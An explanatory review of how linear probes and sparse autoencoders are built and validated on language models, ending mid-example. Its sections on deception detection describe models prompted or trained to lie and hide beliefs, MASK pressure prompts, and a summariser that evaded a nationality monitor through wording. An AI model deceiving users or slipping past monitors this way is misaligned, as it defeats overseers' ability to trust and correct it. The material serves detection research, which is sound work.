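# Probing and feature extraction in language models: methods and their validation

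## What probes and feature extractors do, and what their results can show

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Between the text and the prediction, it computes many long lists of numbers called activations. Probes and feature extractors are tools for finding out what those numbers represent.

A probe is a small classifier. Its builder chooses a property, such as whether a statement is false, collects examples with and without it, and trains the classifier to separate the two groups using only the language model's activations. A feature extractor searches a large collection of activations for recurring components, without a property chosen in advance, and people then try to work out what each component stands for.

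Researchers use probes and feature extractors to study how models work, and some companies also run probes as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes Google now runs on its Gemini models. Probes are appealing largely because they add little computation, since the model already computes the activations they use. Their scores are harder to interpret, because a probe can score well without detecting the property it is named after.

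### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that appears in several experiments below, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

Each layer computes an update for every token, drawing on the tokens before it, and adds that update to the token's vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. An activation is one token's vector at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a 100-token prompt gives 3,200 activations, and anyone building a probe has to decide which of them to use.

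The layers share one running vector, the residual stream, so a later layer can use information that an earlier one wrote there. *Talking Heads* traces this in two language models, where some components write to a few dimensions of the residual stream and later layers read from those dimensions.

### Directions and scores

A direction is a vector in the same space as the activations. The probe scores an activation by taking its dot product with the direction, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. If activations have only three numbers and the direction is (2, 0, −1), the activation (3, 5, 1) scores 6 + 0 − 1 = 5, and the activation (1, 5, 4) scores 2 + 0 − 4 = −2. With a threshold of 0, the probe flags the first activation but not the second.

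The middle number has no effect here because the direction has a zero in that place. The score measures only how far an activation lies along one line. Training a linear probe means finding a direction (and usually a constant to add) that gives high scores to examples with the property and low scores to those without it. A common way to score a text of many tokens is to average the scores of its tokens.

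Researchers can also use a direction to change the model as it runs. In steering, they add the direction to the activations and check whether the behaviour shifts as predicted. In ablation, they remove it.

### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

A dot product can pick out a concept only if the model represents that concept, at least roughly, along a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is that models do this. Part of its appeal comes from older work on word vectors, where the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's present popularity to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022).

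The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature, meaning every property that the model represents internally, while the weak form covers only some features. Lee and colleagues object that the weak form is nearly untestable, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. They propose tying each claim to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. The claim is then that some linear function of the layer's activations predicts the feature on that dataset with an error below a stated tolerance.

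A probe's accuracy can depend a good deal on the choice of feature. The survey describes a small model that other researchers trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The model already contained the information about the board, but the first set of labels did not match how the model represented it.

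A second hypothesis concerns how many features fit into one vector. It would be convenient, as Elhage and colleagues remark, if each neuron (a single unit of the network) stood for one clean feature, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as a sum:

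x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here x is the activation, each f is a feature's direction, and each a is that feature's strength on the token. The number of features, m, is much larger than the number of dimensions, and nearly all the strengths are zero on any one token.

A two-dimensional example shows why the zeros matter. Suppose three features have directions at equal angles around a circle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0) and the three scores are 2, −1 and −1. A threshold at zero picks out the right feature. If the first two features are both active with strength 2, the activation is about (1, 1.73), and each of them scores 1 instead of 2. This interference comes from the overlap between directions, and it stays tolerable as long as few features are active together. *How Many Features Can a Language Model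 Store* (2026) shows mathematically that the number of storable features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even when a linear readout has to recover each one. It does not show how much of this capacity a trained model uses.

### Features that need more than one dimension

Some concepts need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) count a feature as multi-dimensional only if no rotation of its axes splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude, if they vary independently, would therefore count as two one-dimensional features. The days of the week appear to pass the test. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found the days arranged in a circle in calendar order, and the months in another. Each circle lies in a plane,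 so reading a position on it takes two directions.

Engels and colleagues reported that mentioning a time early in the day moved the activation slightly towards the previous day, which suggested that the circle of weekdays represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and found shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as far, and steering along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring.

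A model that represents months as a circle does not necessarily use the circle to calculate. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating halfway round the circle. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Engels and colleagues had concluded from interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that these models do use the circles in such tasks. The two findings may be compatible, since a model could use the circle to identify the starting month and then calculate with ordinary numbers.

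Lee and colleagues list further exceptions, including numbers that lie along a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form of the hypothesis "almost certainly false" but accepts that directions approximate some features well over a useful range. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. Linear tools are a reasonable place to start, but if a linear probe fails, that does not show that the model lacks the concept.

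### Supervised probes and unsupervised extractors

Probing came before feature extraction. In the survey *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) identifies the earliest examples as two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The word "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, in which Alain and Bengio (2016) studied image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, one of those classifiers, the probes' error on held-out images fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% near the end.

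A probe is supervised, meaning it learns from labels, so it can only test for the property that was labeled. Any flaw in the labels passes into the probe. Sparse autoencoders, the most common feature extractors for language models, need no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few active units, called latents, out of a very large set, called the dictionary. For Llama-3-8B, Korznikov and colleagues used dictionaries of 131,072 latents. Each latent has its own direction, and these directions are a guess at the f's in the sum above.

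Feature extraction can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. For example, one latent extracted from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its activation pushes the model's output towards the bridge. But someone has to name each latent by reading the text on which it is active. The latents may also not match the model's features, even if they reconstruct its activations accurately.

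### Measuring errors

Suppose a probe gives three positive examples (those with the property) scores of 4, 2.5 and 1, and three negative examples scores of 3, 0.5 and −1. With a threshold of 2, it wrongly flags the negative that scored 3, so the false positive rate (the share of negatives flagged) is one third. It also misses the positive that scored 1, so the false negative rate (the share of positives missed) is one third. Raising the threshold to 3.5 lowers the false positive rate to zero but raises the false negative rate to two thirds.

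AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. The six examples make nine positive-negative pairs, and the positive scores higher in seven, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a probe with an excellent AUROC can still raise many false alarms at a badly chosen threshold.

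All these figures depend on the test data. An in-distribution test uses new examples of the same kind as the training data, such as a random fifth of the original dataset that the builder set aside. An out-of-distribution test uses examples of a different kind. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did not work well on very long ones, which a test on more short prompts would not have revealed.

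### Three claims about a result

A good score from a probe, or a convincing latent, can support three different claims:

1. A classifier can decode the property from the activations.
2. The tool responds to the named concept, and not to a spurious correlate, meaning something else that goes with the label in the training data.
3. The model uses the information when it produces its output.

A high score on held-out data of the same kind is enough to support the claim about decoding, provided the classifier has not memorised its examples. This claim is modest because, as Alain and Bengio point out, layers only rearrange information about the input and never add to it. A linear probe measures how easy the rearranged version is to read.

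Showing that a probe detects the concept it is named for requires data in which that concept and its likely correlates vary independently. If the false statements in a training set are all longer than the true ones, a probe trained to detect falsehood may be detecting length instead, and a test on data from the same distribution will not reveal this.

To support the claim that a model uses the information a probe decodes, researchers have to intervene on the activations and observe the output, because probes can also decode information that the model's task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. Probes could still decode the tense of new sentences from these models with about 80% accuracy, where guessing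 gives 50%. Much of this tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with.

Evidence that a model uses a direction also does not show what the direction represents, because the researcher may have mislabeled it.

A deception probe shows how much the claims can differ. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pairs of conversations in which the assistant begins to state the same true fact. The conversations in each pair differ only in whether the opening instruction describes the assistant as honest or deceptive. A logistic regression probe, averaged over the tokens of the unfinished fact, reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out pairs, so it clearly decodes which instruction the model was given.

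The same probe's score fell to 0.706 on a set of role-playing scenarios in which the honest and deceptive versions have the same instructions but different answers from the assistant. It stayed above 0.95 on another new set in which, as in training, only the instructions differ. These results would fit a probe that tracks how the instructions frame the assistant rather than deception in general.

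Steering gave little evidence that the model uses the logistic regression directions. Bajwa and Poesio added these directions to a block of neighbouring layers and asked the model whether an honest transcript was deceptive. They scaled the change in its answer so that 1 equals the full gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. On the familiar kind of data, the strongest push towards deception moved the answer only 0.13 towards "deceptive", and the strongest push away from deception also moved it towards "deceptive", by 0.37. On the two new datasets, another language model rated the deceptiveness of the model's text from 1 to 10, and the ratings stayed within 1.4 points of their starting level.

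These failures come from one probe on a fairly small model. A similar probe from Apollo Research, a safety organisation, scored 0.964 on the role-playing set with a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Bajwa and Poesio also steered with a simpler direction, the difference between the average deceptive and the average honest activation, and this moved the model's answer on the familiar data by 1.53. The model may well hold information about deception that affects its judgements, but the probe with the perfect score found a direction that uses little of that information.

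## Defining the concept and collecting labelled examples

The labels used to train Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe recorded only which opening instruction the model was given. Treating them as labels for deception assumes that an instruction to be deceptive puts the model into a deceptive state, and the training data contain no test of that assumption.

Before collecting examples, someone building a probe has to decide what the concept is a property of. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes for three concepts that a company might want to monitor. The first, high stakes, is a property of the situation. The second, harmfulness, is a property of the reply, which counts as harmful if following it could plausibly injure a person. The third, instruction-following, depends on both the reply and the request. A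 careful reader can label all three from the text, but lying is harder to label because it depends on what the model believes.

### Labelling what the model believes

A positive example for a lie detector has to be a statement that contradicts what the model believes. If a model writes that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1905, the statement is false, but the model may be lying or may have the date wrong. If every false statement is labelled as a lie, the probe learns from a mixture of lies and mistakes, and may end up detecting unlikely statements in general.

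*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,500 examples built around this distinction. It treats a belief as the answer a model gives when nothing pushes it to lie, provided the model answers related questions consistently. Each example has a pressure prompt, which gives the model a reason to misstate a particular fact, and neutral prompts about the same fact. The model answers the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, also answers two indirect questions. Another language model then identifies which version of the fact the model commits to in each answer, and a program compares the answer under pressure with the belief. The example counts as a lie if the two differ. It does not count as a lie if the answer under pressure is evasive, or if the neutral answers are inconsistent, in which case the model has no belief on the matter.

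The procedure makes errors. Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand, and their labels agreed with the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases. They also asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, and its reports matched the labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had not been evasive. The procedure does not test for intent to mislead. Ren and colleagues tried to build intent into the scenarios, and their rules for writing pressure prompts are useful to anyone making a similar set:

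- avoid phrases such as "new evidence suggests", which may change what the model believes;
- avoid obvious fiction, and placeholder names that make the prompt look like a test;
- use facts that people can verify, and leave out matters of opinion;
- count only false statements, because omissions need a different test.

Belief checks can also filter ordinary datasets. For their NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) wanted to train a spam probe on emails that the model itself recognises as spam. They asked the model whether each email was spam, and kept a spam email only if "Yes" scored higher than "No" as the next word, and an ordinary email only if "No" scored higher. This rule keeps emails on which the model is nearly undecided, so they suggest requiring a wider gap between the two scores in future.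 Filtering also makes the test easier than real use, since a deployed probe will also be used on emails that the model misjudges.

### Why deception is hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need to test a deception detector. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. To label an example as strategic deception, researchers must therefore make a claim about the model's goals as well as its beliefs.

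Some deceptive behaviour may be only a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice is probably carrying out a learned response, without aiming to mislead her. Smith and colleagues compare simple cases like this to an opossum playing dead. They also discuss a model that summarises loan applications and learned to describe applicants of certain nationalities more critically. This got past a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model might have planned this or picked up a habit of wording, and its summaries would look the same either way.

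Role-play raises a different doubt. One MASK prompt casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility under the White House, with a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false assurance, but surrounded it with stage directions about its posture and voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who was likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. These answers are only suggestive, because the question may have led the model to consider whether the scenario was real.

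A prompt can also change what the model believes, which undermines the kind of check that MASK relies on. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its opening instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept this identity even after being told it could stop role-playing, and gave it up only after long questioning or prompts resembling jailbreaks. When the instructions were instead "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini dropped the identity once told it could stop. A belief check in a neutral conversation would find that the model believes it is Gemini, and would label its claims to be Qwen as lies in both cases, although the model may have been sincere in the first.

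MASK can also mislabel lies as honest, because each label concerns a single fact. In one example, a church's assistant admits that staff know about a rodent problem, then invents reassuring details about it. MASK labels the reply honest because the label concerns only whether the staff knew. Smith and colleagues note that such errors matter less for MASK's main purpose, which is to compare how often different models lie. Someone training a probe, however, needs each label to be right.

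### Partial remedies

Researchers could instead look for statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its intent. These are easier to collect, and strategic deception usually involves them. But Smith and colleagues point out that reflexes, role-play and changing beliefs make these statements difficult to label too.

Labels can also come from the chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before answering. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, a label of "deceptive" is fairly reliable. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write about it, and a probe trained on these labels may learn to detect talk about deception instead of deception itself.

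Researchers can also train a model to hold a secret and deny it, then check that the secret affects its other behaviour. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of models that other groups had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They then trained 13 reasoning models, some of which treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. They kept only answers whose chain of thought clearly showed the belief. Because they had also trained the models on written reasoning, they checked further by giving some of the models tasks unlike those in training. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should use the feminine form when translating "I went" into French. Such beliefs showed up in 60% of cases for the models built on Qwen 3.5 27B and 78% for those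 built on Qwen 3.6 27B. Even a perfectly consistent model would not reach 100%, because many of the tasks could be done without using the belief.

This is better evidence of belief than most earlier work offers, but it is circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so their examples include only lies that some method can catch. The source of the examples also matters, since probes that did well on models prompted to lie did much worse on these trained models.

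Smith and colleagues also suggest studying models that act as well as talk, because a model's actions can contradict its statements. They further suggest having two equally capable models play a game that rewards lying, and giving one of them the detector. If that model wins clearly more than half the time, the detector is useful, and the test doesn't require anyone to label lies. The test should use several games, because a detector could succeed by learning patterns specific to one game.

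For now, a narrow label is easier to defend than a broad one. A dataset builder can check whether a response "contradicts the answer this model gave to a neutral question", but usually cannot check whether it is "deceptive".

### Contrast pairs and hard negatives

Even correct labels can correlate with something other than the concept, such as the topic of the conversation. Contrast pairs remove many of these correlations by holding most of the text fixed. For the instruction concept, Checkervarty used pairs with the same user messages but different final replies, one of which does what the user asked. A probe that used only the topic would score at chance on these pairs. Two language models labelled each reply, and Checkervarty kept a pair only if both models agreed with the intended labels.

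Pairing controls only for what the two examples share, so it could not stop Bajwa and Poesio's probe from tracking the opening instruction. Similarly, if one reply in every pair is a standard refusal, a probe can succeed just by detecting refusals. Checkervarty's pairs therefore cover several ways of failing to follow an instruction. In some, the user supplies a document and asks for an answer based on it, and the bad reply gives the opposite answer. In others, the user asks a second question and the bad reply paraphrases the reply to the first.

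Such replies are hard examples because they are fluent and on topic, and differ from a good reply only in the respect that matters. A hard negative is a hard example that lacks the property the probe should detect. Cooney and colleagues used hard negatives for lies about secrets. Alongside questions about the user's gender, which their models lie about, they asked whether the model knew the user's age or hair colour. A model without that knowledge can honestly give much the same denial, so the wording does little to distinguish honest answers from lies.

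### On-policy and off-policy examples

On-policy examples are text written by the model being studied. Off-policy examples come from elsewhere, such as a public dataset or another language model, and the studied model only reads them. Off-policy text is easy to obtain, and its author can control what it contains. But a model reading someone else's lie may not be in the same internal state as a model telling one. Smith and colleagues note that a detector of known falsehoods might respond whenever the text contains a statement the model represents as false, even if a researcher wrote that statement and attributed it to the model.

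On-policy examples avoid this problem, but the model has to produce the behaviour and someone has to label the outputs. Prompts that work for one model may not work for another. Smith and colleagues tried a dataset in which the user says that a correct answer to a biology question will help with building a weapon, and asks for a single-letter answer. The design only works if a model that knows the answer deceives the user by giving a wrong letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter but then explained that it had done so on purpose, so these responses don't really count as deception.

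How much the source of the text matters seems to depend on the concept. Checkervarty reports that *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of the generation method varied greatly between behaviours, and was largest for those that depend on the intent behind a response rather than its surface form. If so, text from a source other than the model being probed should work well enough for a probe that detects lists, but less well for one that detects deception. Kirch and colleagues also concluded that a probe may need much more diverse training data to work in a new domain.

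A fair comparison would vary only the source of the text. Cooney and colleagues trained one probe on supplied statements and another on the model's own answers. The second probe also used a follow-up question and read a different token, so the effect of the source cannot be isolated from these results.

### Choosing how many kinds to generate

Builders often ask a language model to write their training examples, and have to decide how many to request. The usual advice is to favour many kinds of example over many examples of each kind. Checkervarty tested when this advice helps.

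The main experiments used probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT, a 27-billion-parameter model. Four other language models wrote between 10 and 590 training conversations per probe, and fourteen held-out test distributions supplied the scores: four each for the high-stakes and harmful concepts and six for instruction-following. Checkervarty fitted a curve to each set of scores:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ)

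Here A is the AUROC with n training examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its gain. If a probe starts at 0.55 and levels off at 0.95, m is the number of examples it needs to reach 0.75.

The median half-gain size was 22 examples for both high-stakes and harmful, and 164 for instruction-following. The ordering held on three smaller models and with real examples in place of generated ones. The concept and test distribution together accounted for 42–45% of the variation in half-gain size (on a log scale), while the generator, probed model and prompt detail together accounted for less than 10%.

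Instruction-following might need more data because each kind of failure is harder to learn. To test this, Checkervarty sorted the training examples into kinds, one for each test distribution, and compared probes trained only on the matching kind with probes trained on the full mixture. The half-gain sizes below are medians for examples generated from prompts that described the kinds. Transfer is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others.

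| Concept | Kinds | Half-gain size, matching kind only | Half-gain size, mixture | Transfer, generated examples | Transfer, real examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 4 | 7 | 8 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful | 4 | 7 | 18 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Instruction-following | 6 | 11 | 117 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

For every concept, a probe needs 7 to 11 examples to learn a single kind, so the kinds are about equally easy to learn. The concepts differ in how well one kind can substitute for another. When Checkervarty removed the matching kind from the generated mixture, high-stakes probes still achieved 95% of the gain, while instruction probes achieved 67%.

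A team can run the transfer test before seeing any real traffic. Suppose it wants an instruction-following probe and has listed six kinds of failure, including needless refusals and answers that contradict a supplied document. It must choose between writing many examples of needless refusals, which are easy to produce, and covering all six kinds.

1. The team generates a few dozen examples of each kind, with and without the failure, and tags them by kind.
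2. It trains a probe on one kind, measures the AUROC on the other five, and repeats this for every kind. The median is the transfer score, T.
3. It estimates how many times more examples the mixture needs than a single kind does. With K kinds, Checkervarty's rule is R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

The rule sets R to 1 when one kind fully covers the others (T = 1), and to K when it does not help with them at all (T = 0.5). With generated examples, T is 0.80, so R is 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.2 = 3. A single kind needs 11 examples, so the estimated half-gain size is 3 × 11 = 33, well below the measured 117. With real examples, T is 0.59 and R is 5.1. A single kind then needs 17 examples, so the estimate is about 87, close to the measured 75.

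The team should therefore generate all six kinds and plan for several hundred examples, since half the gain is not enough and the instruction probes were still improving at 350 examples or beyond. For a high-stakes probe, R is only about 1.1, so extra kinds would add little, and about 80 examples bring the probe within a few hundredths of its best AUROC.

Generated examples can make transfer look better than it is. Probes trained on generated refusals scored 0.90 on the other generated kinds, but only 0.56 with real examples, barely above guessing. A team that relied on the generated score might have settled for refusals alone. The test is worth repeating with real examples, even if there are only a few dozen. The rule's prediction was within a factor of two of the measured multiplier on twelve of fourteen test distributions with real examples, but on only eight of thirteen with generated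 ones. In the worst case, it predicted 3 and the measured value was 32.

The test can also find only the kinds of failure that the team listed. Checkervarty's lists were based on how the test distributions were built, an advantage that a team starting from nothing would not have. The results cover only three concepts, so the ordering is better established than the exact sizes.

### Working with very few positive examples

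Positive examples are sometimes scarce. For example, a well-behaved model may produce thousands of ordinary conversations and only a few confirmed cases of misbehaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim simulated this scarcity with 1 to 10 positive examples, using spam emails given to Gemma-2-9b and dishonest answers that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote to MASK prompts. They compared training on equal numbers of positives and negatives with training on the few positives and all the available negatives, which were 1,750 ordinary emails or 340 honest answers.

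The extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK, averaged over the five best types of probe. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probes caught 9 percentage points more of the spam and 3 points more of the dishonest answers. The AUROC gain almost disappeared with 50 to 150 positives. The benefit did not clearly carry over to spam text messages, where the probes with 1 to 10 positives gained 0.012 in AUROC but caught 3 points less of the spam at the same false positive rate.

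Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o-mini to write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way worked best for the five best types of probe, raising AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Across all thirteen types, tripling worked best. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance generally fell, most of all when there were very few real examples. The probes had probably begun to learn the generator's style, and a manual check found that some of the generated emails were very similar to one another. Spam is also familiar and easy for a language model to imitate. A generator may do much worse with a form of misbehaviour that people have seen only a few times, and its users would find it hard to judge the new examples.

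## Fitting a probe

Once the examples have labels, fitting a linear probe takes little computing. The harder part is making the choices around the fit without letting the test data influence them. The usual order is:

1. Split the examples into training, validation and test sets.
2. Run the language model on every example and save its activations at several layers and token positions.
3. Standardise the activations, using means and standard deviations from the training set.
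4. Fit a probe for each combination of layer, position and regularisation strength (a setting that limits how closely the probe can fit its training data).
5. Keep the combination with the best validation score.
6. Score that one probe on the test set, once.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, followed this order to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether it would answer a maths or coding question correctly. They set aside a fifth of the training data for validation. They tried eight regularisation strengths between 0.001 and 10,000 at every layer and each of the last few prompt tokens.

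The single test at the end matters because the winning validation score is the best of hundreds, so some of it is luck. One of the models was GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the winning probe for its medium reasoning setting had an AUROC of 0.921 on validation data and 0.629 on test data. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the two scores were 0.840 and 0.850. Luck in selection may not explain the whole drop on GSM8K, but the validation score greatly overstated how well the probe worked there.

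### Choosing the layer and the token position

When the test data resemble the training data, probes on many different layers often perform about equally well. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. They tested every second layer of four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In a typical case, the confidence intervals for eight of those layers overlapped with the best layer's.

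The choice of layer can matter much more when the probe has to work on new data. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on questions where a supplied passage contradicts what the model knows. He then applied them to claims that Qwen2.5-7B had extracted from biographies with one altered year, to test whether they could distinguish claims that restored the true year from claims that copied the false one. The AUROC was 0.98 at the last layer and 0.53 at layer 22. Accuracy on held-out data of the original kind did not predict how well a layer would transfer. It was higher at layer 20 (0.88) than at the last layer (0.82), yet layer 20 had an AUROC of only 0.63 on the biographies. Random directions scored from 0.09 to 0.91 on this small comparison, so part of the difference between layers may be chance. Still, a builder who expects new kinds of data should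 choose the layer on a validation set that includes some, and test on a different new kind.

Token position matters mainly because it determines how much the model has read or written by that point. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) compared probes for hallucination, meaning false answers, in English, Hindi and a mixture of the two. In all nine combinations of model and language, a linear probe did better on an activation from the answer than on one from the prompt. For Mistral in English, the probe's AUROC was 0.894 on the answer activation and 0.755 on the prompt activation. A probe used before the model answers cannot use an activation from the answer.

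### Leaks between the splits

A test set gives a reliable estimate only if none of its data has been used in training or selection. Near-duplicates are a common source of leakage. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) traced inflated probe accuracy to short, formulaic responses whose averaged activations were almost or exactly identical. When a random split put copies on both sides, the probe could score well by matching a test vector to its copy in the training set.

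Leakage between contrast pairs lowers a probe's test accuracy instead of raising it, because the near-copies have opposite labels. Yen's training data consisted of pairs, one example with a conflict and one without. When a random split separated the members of a pair, a probe at layer 8 had an accuracy of 0.244, far below chance. Keeping each pair on one side of the split raised it to 0.56. Splitting by group prevents both kinds of leak, because all versions of an example stay together. Mishra and colleagues did this by keeping the right and wrong answers to each question on the same side. They also resampled whole questions when they calculated confidence intervals, since the two answers are not independent.

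Choosing the layer on test data also leaks information, which is easy to overlook because the probe never trains on those data. Suppose sixteen probes are all useless and their errors are independent. On a test set of 100 positives and 100 negatives, the best of them will have an AUROC of about 0.57 on average. Layers of the same model are not independent, so the real inflation is usually smaller. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) acknowledges that its evaluation data were held out when fitting the probe but not when choosing where to read the activations.

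Mishra and colleagues also chose layers this way. They had a language model rewrite each exam item in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and a casual internet post. They trained on textbook prose and, for each style, reported results from the layer that did best on that style's test set. AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 from textbook prose to the other three styles. The drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.160 across the three rules they tried for choosing the layer. A deployed probe uses the same layer for every style, so fixing the layer beforehand gives a more realistic figure.

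Preprocessing can also leak information from the test set if the builder computes means, standard deviations or other fitted quantities from the full dataset. Processing text inconsistently is a separate mistake. Yen found that his code had added the start-of-text token twice for Mistral. The probe scored 0.534 with the extra token, and removing that token changed both the selected layer and the score.

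### Three ways to find a direction

Raw activations are awkward inputs. As *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) shows, their dimensions have different means, very different variances and strong correlations with one another. Standardising corrects the means and variances. For each dimension j, the builder subtracts the training mean m and divides by the training standard deviation s:

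zⱼ = (xⱼ − mⱼ) / sⱼ

Without this step, regularisation treats the dimensions unequally, because a dimension with large numbers can affect the score through a small weight.

The simplest way to get a direction w is to subtract the average negative activation from the average positive one. This is the difference of means:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

It has no settings to tune. A natural threshold is the score of the point midway between the two averages.

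Linear discriminant analysis also takes account of how the activations vary within each class. If Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the variance of every dimension and how each pair of dimensions varies together, the direction is:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Multiplying by the inverse of Σ has the same effect as whitening the activations, which means rescaling and mixing their dimensions until all have unit variance and no correlation, and then taking the difference of means. The difficulty is estimating Σ. With 4,096 dimensions it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer examples than dimensions the estimate has no inverse. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), which used discriminant analysis to tell human text from machine text, therefore used a shrinkage estimator. This mixes the estimate S with a multiple of the identity matrix I, where v is the average variance:

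Σ = (1 − α)S + αvI

At α = 0 this is ordinary discriminant analysis. At α = 1 the correlations disappear and the direction becomes the difference of means.

Logistic regression, the most common choice, fits the direction to the labels themselves. It turns the score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

and looks for the w and b that minimise

−(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

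Σᵢ means a sum over the n training examples, and y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The first part is large when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong label. The second is the L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. The penalty is essential because activations have so many dimensions, and with fewer examples than dimensions, some direction will almost always separate the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. As λ grows, the probe's direction approaches the difference of means, provided the two classes are the same size.

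Someone with very few positive examples cannot spare any for choosing λ. In their main experiments with 1 to 10 positives, Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed the penalty in advance and used no validation set. They also weighted the errors so that both classes counted equally overall. With 10 positives and 1,750 negatives, an error on one positive then counts as much as errors on 175 negatives.

### Accuracy and robustness

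A two-dimensional example shows the gain from discriminant analysis and what that gain depends on. Suppose the positive activations are centred on (1, 0) and the negative ones on (−1, 0). Within each class, both dimensions are normally distributed with unit variance, and their correlation is 0.8.

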